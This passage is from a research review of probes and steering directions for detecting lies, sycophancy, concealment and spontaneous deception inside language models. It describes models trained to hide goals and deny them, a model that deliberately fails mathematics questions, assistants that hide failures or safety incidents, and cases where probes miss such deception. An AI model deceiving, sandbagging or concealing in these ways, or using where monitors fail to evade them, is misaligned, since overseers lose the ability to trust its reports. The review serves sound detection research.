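They trained four kinds of probe. The simplest fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers and averages the results. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The third also uses how activations vary together across tokens, and the fourth is the small transformer, which they call the axial probe. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the linear version has 30,726 parameters and the axial probe has 7.6 million.

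On new transcripts from the same 28 families, the linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925 in Qwen3.5 397B, and the axial probe reached 0.998. The linear result would be surprising if the families had nothing in common, because under the worked example's assumptions, each of 28 unrelated types would have to shift activations along its own axis by about 11 standard deviations for a pooled linear probe to do so well. But 19 of the families are visibly similar, since they consist mainly of conversations that end with a follow-up question about the model's previous reply.

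### Lies that the text cannot reveal

The main test of hidden lies used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. Cooney had created seven, and Hollinsworth and colleagues added an eighth, which recommends a fictional cloud company. They asked each model about its own goal and the other models' goals. A denial was a lie if the goal was the model's own and honest otherwise. They removed the model's written reasoning, which would have revealed the lie, and trained new FIBS probes for each model.

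The table also includes a baseline without a probe, called self-report. After the denial, they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed

log P("No") − log P("Yes")

from the model's own probabilities for its next words. A higher value means the model is more inclined to admit a lie.

| Hidden behaviour | Linear probes | Axial probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the cloud company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
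| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Praises apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Fails mathematics questions in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

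These scores are well above 0.50, the score expected on a new kind of lie if the model represented each kind separately. The linear probes did nearly as well as the axial probe, so for these lies most of the usable information is along one direction per layer. The axial probe would still be unreliable for detecting lies. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, it caught a median of 40% of the lies, ranging from 5% for the mathematics model to 94% for the cloud company model.

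The cloud company model is a useful control because it has the hidden goal only when a line in its prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For free users it behaves like the original model, so the same denial of the goal is true. At the threshold that caught 94% of the lies to enterprise customers, the axial probe flagged 2% of the denials to free users. The wording and topic of the denial can't explain this difference. They may explain some of the ranking, though, because even for free users the model's denials of this goal tended to score above its other honest denials (AUROC 0.75).

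The mathematics model is the clearest failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't reliably believe it has the hidden goal when the conversation doesn't mention it. A more compute-intensive detector, a model trained to answer questions about activations, also did worst on this case. When they put a mathematics question and the model's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as a sign that the reminder restored the belief. However, the reminder also put evidence of the lie into the text, since the model now denies underperforming just after getting a question wrong. The probe was trained on that kind of falsehood, so the improvement doesn't show that it can detect lies that the text doesn't reveal.

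A second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. All four probes scored 0.98 or higher in every model with at least 9 billion parameters, but between 0.61 and 0.80 in the smallest model, which has 2 billion. Anyone who knows the history can identify these lies from the text, so they are hidden only from a monitor with the same censorship. An AI judge with different training labelled the answers this way. The test set excluded the 81 to 92% of answers that the judge found neither clearly deceptive nor fully truthful. For some models, the honest answers came from only a few questions. A probe could have learned to recognise the questions or the official tone rather than deception.

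Linear probes do worse on the test with hints from an answer key. At a threshold set on honest FIBS transcripts, they detected at most 42% of the lies when the reasoning was absent. The axial probe detected between 53 and 97% with few false alarms in all but the two smallest models, where it also flagged many honest answers. A single direction may therefore capture more of the signal for some kinds of hidden lie than for others.

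### One follow-up question for every lie

All of these scores depend on a follow-up question. In the test of hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues added "Did you respond truthfully?" after the denial, inserted "Yes." as the model's reply, and computed the probe's score. They did the same with "No." and subtracted the second score from the first. The subtraction cancels out the effect of a role in the prompt if that role raises both scores equally.

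But the follow-up question also changes what the probe has to detect. Inventing a citation and concealing an assumption about the user's gender are different deceptions, but both end in a false "Yes" to this question. The FIBS training data contain many false answers to nearly the same question, "Did you respond truthfully just now?", so the final false answer is not a new kind of deception, even though the earlier lie is.

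In the worked example, suppose that a false "Yes" shifts the third axis by 3, whatever lie came before it. A probe trained on such answers would score 0.98 on any held-out kind of lie, even if the original lies had no direction in common, because the researchers had converted every lie into the same false "Yes".

The result would still be informative about the model, because to represent "Yes" as false, the model has to track whether its previous reply was true, across lies as different as a false denial of bias and a false denial of sabotage. That is a common representation in a sense, and a monitor can use it. But it may arise only when someone asks about the reply, in which case it wouldn't show that the model represented the lies in a common way while telling them.

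The success of self-report supports this reading. Its median AUROC is as high as the axial probe's, so the follow-up question recovers much of the information without any probe. A probe could get the same result by detecting that the model was unlikely to give the inserted "Yes". Von Klinski and colleagues found that some lie detectors make errors because they are sensitive to how likely a reply is. Inserting both answers doesn't remove the problem, because a model inclined to confess will assign a lower probability to "Yes" and a higher one to "No".

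Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because the two measures succeed on different lies. Self-report was much better on the two gender models, while the axial probe was better on flattery and invented citations. On the political questions, self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 in the Qwen models, below the probes in most of them. So the probes must use some information that isn't in the model's answer. The gender models' answers also contained information about the lie that the FIBS probes missed.

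A follow-up question does not by itself remove the influence of a role. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when the true and false answers both followed the same role-play prompt. They define lies by what the model says in its default role, so the probe may have tracked the character's beliefs instead. In the free-tier result from the cloud company model, the probe could likewise be tracking what the model believes in its current role.

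### The same models with less varied training data

Cooney tested two activation probes on the original hidden-goal models and got much weaker results. The instruction probe is trained in the usual way, on factual sentences that each follow a prompt to be honest or dishonest. The "Did you lie?" probe is trained on a model's own true and false answers about which country a city is in, each followed by "Did you lie?" Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

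| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The instruction probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time. But its threshold had been set on ordinary chats and separated the two poorly here, so balanced accuracy exaggerates how much of the signal disappeared.

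The drop could come from the new kind of lie or from the training that instilled it. Cooney separated the two by giving the same secret, that the user is a woman or that the user is a man, to a Qwen 3.5 27B without that training and prompting it to deny the secret. The instruction probe's AUROC was only 0.68, so it fails on this kind of lie with or without the special training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.90 to 0.93, although its training lies were all about cities. This would be expected if the follow-up question turns different kinds of lies into one kind, but the two probes also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the question's effect.

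The "Did you lie?" probe got worse only when the lie came from training. A change in the activations can't easily explain this, because Cooney trained a separate probe for each model. Perhaps the models had learned to deny so automatically that they no longer represented the denial as false, in which case some of the statements labelled as lies weren't lies. There is better evidence of what these models believed than in most such studies. A model that secretly assumed the user was a woman used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. On unfamiliar tasks of this kind, the gender models built on one base model assumed the intended gender 60% of the time, and those built on the other did so 78% of the time, so we can't be sure that any single denial was a lie.

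Training on more varied instructions did not improve the instruction probe. When Cooney replaced its training data with the varied sets of Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies from 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. This is compatible with the better results from FIBS, which varies the situations, the speakers and the form of the falsehood as well as the instructions.

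Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with the "Did you lie?" probe on the seven shared behaviours, leaving out their follow-up question and keeping the model's reasoning in the transcript. The median AUROC was 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. A single linear probe trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers it used.

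Much of the improvement therefore came from combining layers and tokens, and a single direction at one layer gained between 0 and 0.11. That gain is hard to attribute to the training data, because the two studies also used different questions and different honest answers. The reasoning in the transcript also often states the hidden goal, so the probes could have detected a contradiction in the text. A stricter test would train a linear FIBS probe without any of the families that ask a model whether its last answer was true, then apply it directly to the denials, with no reasoning or follow-up question.

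## Whether sycophancy and misleading true statements share the representation of lying

A direction that separates true statements from false ones can detect sycophancy only if the model still represents the user's claim as false when it agrees with the user. Misleading true statements are harder to detect this way because they contain no falsehood.

Probes trained on factual statements did little better than chance on sycophantic replies in Llama 3.3 70B, although some of those replies may have been sincere. To find out why, it helps to separate agreeing with the user from saying something false.

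### Agreement, truth and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise using exchanges about simple sums and facts. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks, a reply of 5 is sycophantic agreement, whereas replying 6 to a user who said 6 is genuine agreement. Either reply can also flatter the user ("You are brilliant"), which counts as sycophantic praise whether or not the answer is right. Praise has no correct answer to check against, so they introduced the user as a mathematics professor, for whom praise over a simple subtraction would be unwarranted.

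They kept only questions the model could answer. When asked neutrally, the model had to give the correct answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assign it about 2.7 times the probability of the next best answer. They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour, comparing its examples with all the other examples.

In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so these layers represented agreement without distinguishing the two kinds. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with similarities below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

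Each behaviour also responded to its own direction. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3 30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point. The effects were much smaller on a harder set of common misconceptions, where steering raised sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to 52.7% and left genuine agreement almost unchanged.

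These results count against the idea that sycophancy is simply a habit of agreeing that the model applies too often. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to deception. Their results don't require a special representation of sycophancy, because an agreement direction and an ordinary truth direction could together produce the same pattern. Suppose the activation at the end of a reply is

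x = g·a + τ·t

where g is +1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, τ is +1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false, and a and t are perpendicular directions for agreement and truth. If the four combinations are equally common, the difference of means points along a − t for sycophantic agreement and along a + t for genuine agreement. The cosine similarity of these two directions is

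(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

This expression is close to 1 in early layers, where the model has represented agreement but not yet truth. It falls to 0 when agreement and truth are equally strong, and a value of 0.07 means that the truth vector t is about 93% as long as the agreement vector a. Affirmative and negated statements gave an expression of the same form, with polarity in place of agreement.

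The two directions would also explain why steering with a − t was so selective. When the user is wrong, agreeing means saying something false, so adding a and subtracting t both make the sycophantic answer more likely. When the user is right, agreeing means telling the truth, so adding a makes agreement more likely but subtracting t makes it less likely. If a and t are equally long, these effects cancel and genuine agreement would hardly change, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found.

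A direct test would compare the sycophantic direction with a truth direction fitted to the same facts without a user. If a and t have the lengths estimated for layer 25, the sycophantic direction should have a cosine similarity of about 0.68 with the direction for falsehood. A much lower value would suggest that the model represents sycophancy differently from other false statements. The test would still cover only text given to the model, because Vennemeyer and colleagues supplied the replies. Without steering, the model almost never agreed with a claim it could identify as false.

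Pandey found cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model, between a direction for sycophancy and one for false statements. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey compared right and wrong answers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied. The direction therefore shows that the model represents the user's claim as false, but not that it represents its own agreement as a lie.

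Pandey's evidence that models use this information is mixed. Silencing the attention heads that mattered most for both tasks raised sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy at judging facts. The heads apparently make this model less likely to agree with a mistaken user. But in Qwen3 8B, silencing the corresponding heads reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. The evidence that they detect it is good, but the signal could weaken or change by the time the model generates its agreement.

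### Giving in on facts and opinions

Models can also be sycophantic about opinions, where no answer is correct. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares this with sycophancy about facts. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects or challenges it, and the user insists, for example by saying "That's plain wrong." The tested model then writes the next reply, and GPT-5 labels it as giving in or holding firm. The table shows the AUROCs of linear probes trained on these replies.

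| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The steering directions for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two similarly and Llama represents them more separately. In Llama, controlling the two directions separately also reduced sycophancy further than controlling one combined direction, from 11% to 9% on facts and from 14% to 7% on opinions.

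The difference between the models may partly reflect how they write. A classifier that used only the words of the replies had AUROCs of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, almost as high as the probes', and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. In one example, Gemma has to defend the correct course of the Nile and replies "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" before claiming to be malfunctioning. Gemma could apologise in the same words in an argument about museums, so a probe could transfer from facts to opinions by detecting apologies. Baez and colleagues did not rule this out, because they did not test whether the word-based classifier also transfers from facts to opinions.

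Even good transfer between facts and opinions would be weak evidence of a shared representation of lying. A model that gives in on an opinion is lying only if it still holds a different view, and the study doesn't establish that. On factual questions, GPT-5-mini wrote the initial correction, so the tested model may not have known the right answer. A direction common to both kinds of sycophancy could represent giving in to pressure, which a model can do without lying.

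Pandey found no such common direction. In the models tested, the direction for agreeing with opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with similarities below 0.14 in absolute value. These prompts involved no earlier correction and no insistence by the user, which may explain the contrast with Gemma 3. If so, facts and opinions share a direction in Gemma because the model is backing down in both cases.

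### An axis built from roles

One can also look for something that deception and sycophancy share without labelling any statement as false. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, did this with the persona directions that *The Geometry of Lies* later tested on denials of knowledge. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to play a series of roles and answer the same questions in each.
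2. Average its activations over all the words it writes in a role, which gives one vector per role.
3. Subtract the average of all the role vectors, then find the directions along which the roles differ most.
4. Project new replies onto the first three of these directions, and train a probe on the resulting three numbers.

The deception set had eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker and a whistleblower. The sycophancy set had five flattering roles and five critical ones. The 13 harmful roles (deceptive or flattering) and the 12 harmless ones (honest or critical) were then combined into a single set of coordinates.

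The experiments tested probes for Llama 3.2 3B on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. The combined coordinates improved transfer for many pairs of datasets, including pairs of one deception and one sycophancy dataset, and helped most where ordinary probes had done badly. Some test sets had only 22 to 40 examples, so the results for individual pairs are uncertain. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them.

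The improvement shows that the roles help to filter out details peculiar to one dataset, but not that what remains is dishonesty. The deceptive roles mislead mainly by choosing what to disclose, and in many of the sycophancy questions the user asks for reassurance about a plan or a quarrel. Three of the sycophancy datasets measure how much a reply validates the user, avoids being direct or accepts the user's framing, none of which requires a false claim. What remains could be a difference in manner, since a spin doctor and a flatterer may both be smooth and accommodating, while a fact checker and a critic are blunter.

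*The Geometry of Lies* has results that help separate manner from dishonesty. The researchers rebuilt the directions for Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on lies. The table shows AUROCs at the middle layer, with false denials of dangerous knowledge listed separately.

| Roles behind the direction | Average on other lies | False denials of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and honest | 0.880 | 0.593 |
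| Flattering and critical | 0.936 | 0.167 |
| Both sets | 0.919 | 0.381 |

The direction built only from flattering and critical roles detected most lies better than the one built from deceptive and honest roles. This could mean that sycophancy and lying share a representation. But the direction failed badly on denials, which is consistent with it representing an accommodating manner instead. Most of those denials are curt, so such a direction would probably score the honest replies higher than the lies, giving an AUROC below 0.5.

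The direction also failed to separate lies from honest denials with identical wording, scoring 0.686, which is within the range of random directions. Adding the sycophantic roles to the deceptive ones didn't clearly help at this scale either. Averaged over 16 layers and all the datasets, transfer was 0.657 with them and 0.686 without them. These tests covered only lies, so they don't contradict the improvement that Mahadik and Skapars found when they tested sycophancy too.

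### Deceiving with true statements

Berger tested whether models can deceive without saying anything false, and whether truth probes detect it when they do. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that isn't false. For example, the honest answer to what a hippopotamus eats is that it is a herbivore, and the false answer is that it is a carnivore. The misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

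Berger told three models to deceive without lying by choosing one of the three answers. After two worked examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Without examples, they chose it 50 and 34 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times with examples, and usually chose the honest answer. At least two of these fairly small models could therefore tell a misleading truth from a lie when asked to, though choosing from a list is much easier than inventing a misleading answer to achieve a goal.

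For the second experiment, Berger trained truth probes on 6,217 other statements. One version of each probe was trained on the statements in isolation and another on the same statements given as answers to questions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer that the probes classified as false.

| Model | Training format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
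| Llama 3.1 8B | Isolated sentences | 84 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers to questions | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | Isolated sentences | 79 | 57 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | Answers to questions | 65 | 82 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Isolated sentences | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Answers to questions | 80 | 64 | 5 |

The probes trained on isolated sentences caught lies significantly more often than misleading answers in all three models. This supports Berger's objection to lie detectors, which Mr. Bronston's answer also illustrates.

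The probes in the table flagged surprisingly many misleading answers. A perfect truth probe would flag them no more often than honest ones, but these probes flagged them 2 to 3 times as often even when trained on isolated sentences, and 4 to 12 times as often when trained on answers to questions. Berger suggests that training on dialogue may have taught the probes to detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

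A simpler explanation is that the probes detect unlikely answers. In the dialogue training data, the true answers usually answer the question well and the false ones are often unlikely, so a probe could learn that difference instead. A remark about what predators hunt is an odd answer to a question about hippopotamuses, whether or not it misleads anyone. An irrelevant but harmless reply, such as that hippopotamuses have four legs, would be a useful control. If the probes flagged such replies as often as misleading ones, they would be responding to poor answers rather than deception. They would then probably miss misleading answers that seem relevant, such as Mr. Bronston's, which satisfied the examiner.

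Berger also fed the answers to the models without the instruction to deceive, so no model was trying to mislead anyone while producing the activations that the probes classified. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model's own intent to deceive would appear in its activations.

There is little evidence so far from more realistic behaviour. *AgentDecept* (2026) applies separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation to records of Gemini agents using tools under pressure, with activations taken from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 57% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns. For the three kinds together, the AUROC was 0.943 and 36% of cases were caught. The lower combined figures suggest that concealment and equivocation are harder to detect, but this is weak evidence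 because most of the deceptive cases involved falsification.

### Withholding a secret

A model can conceal something without making a misleading statement. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for features involved in concealment in Qwen3 4B. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates one component of a layer using a few active features at a time, each labeled with what it responds to. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next.

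Lim and colleagues used 100 prompts in which an instruction gives the model a random string and says, in varying words, that it needs to stay hidden. The user then asks for the string. They counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the string. To find deception features, they started from words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and traced their influence towards the output. They kept features related to secrecy, concealment or negation if changing them reversed the model's behaviour.

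They found 112 such features. The most frequent were labelled "obscuring information" (95 prompts), "negation and inability" (91), "secrets/confidentiality" (86) and "hide/hidden" (78). Suppressing the ten most frequent features made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. Suppressing only "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" also worked in every case, while suppressing other pairs from the top ten worked in 46% of cases on average.

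The features clearly influence whether the model keeps the secret, but keeping a secret isn't necessarily deceptive. A model that replies "I can't share that" withholds the string without causing a false belief, whereas one that replies "There is no such string" is lying. Lim and colleagues put both replies in the same category. Their method was also very unlikely to find anything but secrecy features, because it started from words about secrecy and kept features with related labels. Only two of the labels in the full list mention deception, and neither is among the ten most frequent.

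The controls don't resolve this, because all the comparison features came from the same list. They show that some secrecy features matter more than others, but not that secrecy features matter more than unrelated ones. Strengthening the top ten features also had contradictory effects. The model withheld the string in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but revealed it in 50% of the cases where it had previously withheld it. A better test would keep the secrecy instruction fixed and compare an open refusal with a false denial. Another would use an omission that nobody requested and the prompt doesn't mention, such as the trading assistant's silence about its inside tip.

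### What a direction for falsehood can cover

A truth direction could in principle detect sycophantic agreement with a claim the model represents as false, a false "I don't know", and perhaps insincere praise. It can't detect deception through misleading true statements or silence.

Berger proposes comparing what the model represents as true with what it represents its listener as believing. Earlier work has found representations of other agents' beliefs, so the comparison may be possible. However, one direction for each belief would not be enough. For some claim, let m be +1 if the model represents it as true and −1 if it represents it as false. Let b be +1 if the model expects the listener to believe the claim after the reply, and −1 if not.

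| Case | m | b |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assertion | +1 | +1 |
| Honest correction | −1 | −1 |
| Lie or misleading truth | −1 | +1 |
| Concealment | +1 | −1 |

Mr. Bronston's answer belongs in the third row because his implied claim is the one that matters. Lies and misleading truths would therefore share a representation.

A linear probe on these two numbers still couldn't separate deception from honesty. If the four cases are equally common, the deceptive and honest cases both average (0, 0), and *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess when two classes have the same average. A probe trained only on lies and honest assertions would learn the direction (−2, 0) and give concealment the same score as an honest assertion. The product m·b is −1 for deception and +1 for honesty, but a detector would have to multiply the scores of two probes to compute it.

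A model might also represent this mismatch along a separate direction. That direction would cover lies, misleading truths and concealment, so it would be a better candidate than a truth direction for a general representation of deception. Researchers looking for it would need true and false statements that each mislead in some conversations but not in others, with wording and relevance held fixed.

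## Whether instructed and spontaneous deception share a direction, and whether the model uses it

Researchers trained most of the probes described so far on lies that models were instructed to tell, or on false text that the researchers supplied. Developers worry more about lies that nobody asked for, such as a coding assistant hiding a failed test because the failure would count against it. Instructed lies are much easier to produce, so it matters whether a direction learned from them can also detect spontaneous ones.

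### The same model with and without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt gave the model a role and a fact, and then a user asked about the fact. In one example, the model runs a fleet of delivery vehicles, and a person had to remotely finish a delivery marked "completed". In the instructed version, the prompt defined several kinds of deception and told the model to answer honestly, deceive by fabrication, or deceive by omission. Luikham labelled each of these replies by the instruction the model was given.

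In the spontaneous version, the prompt contained a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs. A faulty guard has injured a worker, and reporting it will bring heavy fines. An AI judge rated each reply for fabrication and omission. Luikham kept the replies in which either fabrication or omission clearly dominated, along with matched honest ones.

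At layer 35 of 80, the difference-of-means directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions. The overlap is therefore well above chance but partial, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

The shared part may represent reporting bad news rather than deception, since in both examples above the honest reply admits a problem and the deceptive one hides it. Scenarios with a motive to hide good news would help separate the two.

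Luikham also trained logistic regression probes in each setting and tested them in the other.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The last figure comes from a probe trained on the final token of the prompt and applied to the model's replies. The probe could have learned to detect the word "deceptively" in the instruction, but the spontaneous prompts contain no such instruction, so something else must have transferred. But the result depends heavily on the layer. In one run, balanced accuracy was 0.50 at layers 20 and 25, 0.64 at layer 30 and 0.87 at layer 35. A developer with no examples of spontaneous deception would not know which layer to choose.

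Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so probes trained on it generalise better. The asymmetry could also arise just because instructed lies are easier to detect. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, with equal noise on every axis, a difference-of-means probe trained on setting A and tested on setting B has the separation

s = δ_A·δ_B / |δ_A| = cos(δ_A, δ_B) × |δ_B|

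where |δ_B| is the separation that a probe trained on B would achieve on B. For spontaneous deception, an AUROC of 0.981 corresponds to a separation of 2.9. With a cosine of 0.5, the instructed probe's separation would be about 1.5, giving an AUROC of 0.85. In the other direction, the same cosine gives an AUROC of 0.999 if instructed lies have a separation of 8.7, which is compatible with their perfect score. The real probes were logistic regressions and the real noise is uneven, so these predictions are only rough, but one shared component could produce both results.

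### Naming the kind of deception

Luikham then trained probes to label each reply as fabrication, omission or honest. The table shows the percentage of each that they labelled correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16.4 | 39.3 | 99.5 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 92.5 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100 | 92.0 | 94.0 |

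The first row suggests that a model can have a common component that represents whether a reply is deceptive, while representing the kind of deception differently in each setting. A monitor could then detect a spontaneous lie without identifying its kind. This fits Ying and colleagues' view that general and specific directions coexist.

However, the third row shows that information about the kind carries over from spontaneous to instructed deception. The poor results in the first row might come from a badly placed threshold. For example, instructed lies might average 6 on the shared component, spontaneous lies 2 and honest replies 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on instructed lies would then put its boundary at about 3. Its AUROC on the spontaneous data would be 0.92, but it would label 84% of the spontaneous lies as honest, so it could assign the right kind to at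 most 16%.

These numbers happen to be close to Luikham's for fabrication, although the probe with the AUROC of 0.918 was trained at a different token from the probe that classified the kinds of deception. Comparing spontaneous fabrications with spontaneous omissions, leaving out the honest replies, would show whether the instructed probe really fails to separate the two.

### Other tests of spontaneous deception

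*Caught and Corrected*, a blog post by Glover from the company CapSen AI, describes an experiment with no instructed lies in the training data. Its 48 scenarios belong to three families: selling a defective product, reporting on one's own failure, and disclosing a finding that threatens the model's continued use. An AI grader labelled about 6,900 replies from three Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.3 70B.

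Difference-of-means probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on scenarios left out of training. Glover ranked each deceptive reply only against honest replies to the same scenario, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting which scenarios make lying more likely. Reply length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68.

The design is good, but the post is a short summary by the company's founder and doesn't compare the grader's labels with human ones. The training data still included other scenarios from the same family. The results therefore support a direction for spontaneous deception within these families but don't show that a probe trained on sales pressure would detect self-preservation.

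Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They had two Llama models write truthful and deceptive replies to prompts from DolusChat, and usually got the deceptive replies by adding an instruction to deceive. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 271 of its 2,979 deceptive test replies without that instruction, and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 122 of its 2,928 without it.

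A linear probe scored a deceptive reply above the truthful reply to the same prompt 90% to 100% of the time when the deception was instructed, but only 53% to 72% of the time when it was spontaneous. The larger model's overall AUROC was 0.98 despite this failure, because only 4% of its deceptive replies were spontaneous. A detector that ranks the other 96% perfectly and those 4% at chance would also score 0.98.

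Many of the missed replies are barely deceptive. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments have been safe. The "truthful" and "deceptive" replies both disclose in nearly the same words that explosives passed through undetected, and the probe gives them almost the same score. Luikham, by contrast, filtered out ambiguous cases before training and testing the probes. The two studies are therefore compatible if instructed lies resemble blatant spontaneous lies more than subtle ones.

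The same experiment tested whether it matters who wrote the training text. Probes trained on the model's own replies scored 0.61 on spontaneous deception in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, compared with 0.54 and 0.53 for probes trained on text from other sources. Using the model's own replies helped, especially in the larger model, but not enough to make a reliable detector.

Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on on-policy lies, but the detectors transferred poorly. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their FIBS probes almost entirely on off-policy text, and the probes detected lies about hidden goals. The variety of the training data probably matters more than whether the model generated it.

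### Steering between the two settings

To test whether the directions also influence what the model says, Luikham subtracted each setting's directions from the activations at layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote its replies. The judge scored these replies from 0 to 100 for the kind of deception being tested.

| Prompts | Kind | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
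| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | 50 | 17 | 14 |
| Told to deceive | Fabrication | 91 | 7 | 38 |
| Told to deceive | Omission | 80 | 14 | 40 |

Random directions of the same strength changed these averages by at most 13 points, so directions from each setting do affect deception in the other. Spontaneous fabrication was too rare for its average to fall much, so Luikham also looked at only the scenarios that had produced it. In this small sample of 29 scenarios, subtracting the instructed direction made 28 replies honest (97%) and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 25 honest (86%), compared with 35% for random directions.

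Other studies also found that steering carries over. The post *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* took an honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B's replies to honest and malicious system prompts and used it to steer impostors in the game Among Us, where they have to lie to win. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one steering method and to 80% with another.

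The 80% result is more convincing, because the first method also badly damaged the model's ordinary replies, and an impostor that plays badly can lose without having become more honest. In a standard comparison, the model's replies under the first method beat the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, compared with 42% under the second.

Glover tested the opposite transfer by steering with a direction from spontaneous deception on prompts that ordered the model to hide the problem. The share of honest replies rose from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model. When the prompt instead included an instruction to be honest, at most 11% of replies were honest. By contrast, Nyoma could read a direction in a much smaller model but could not steer with it. Even in Glover's models, steering worked in only 3 to 9 layers, while detection worked in 17 to 60, so a test in a few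 layers could easily miss the effect of steering.

### The best direction for reading is often not the best for steering

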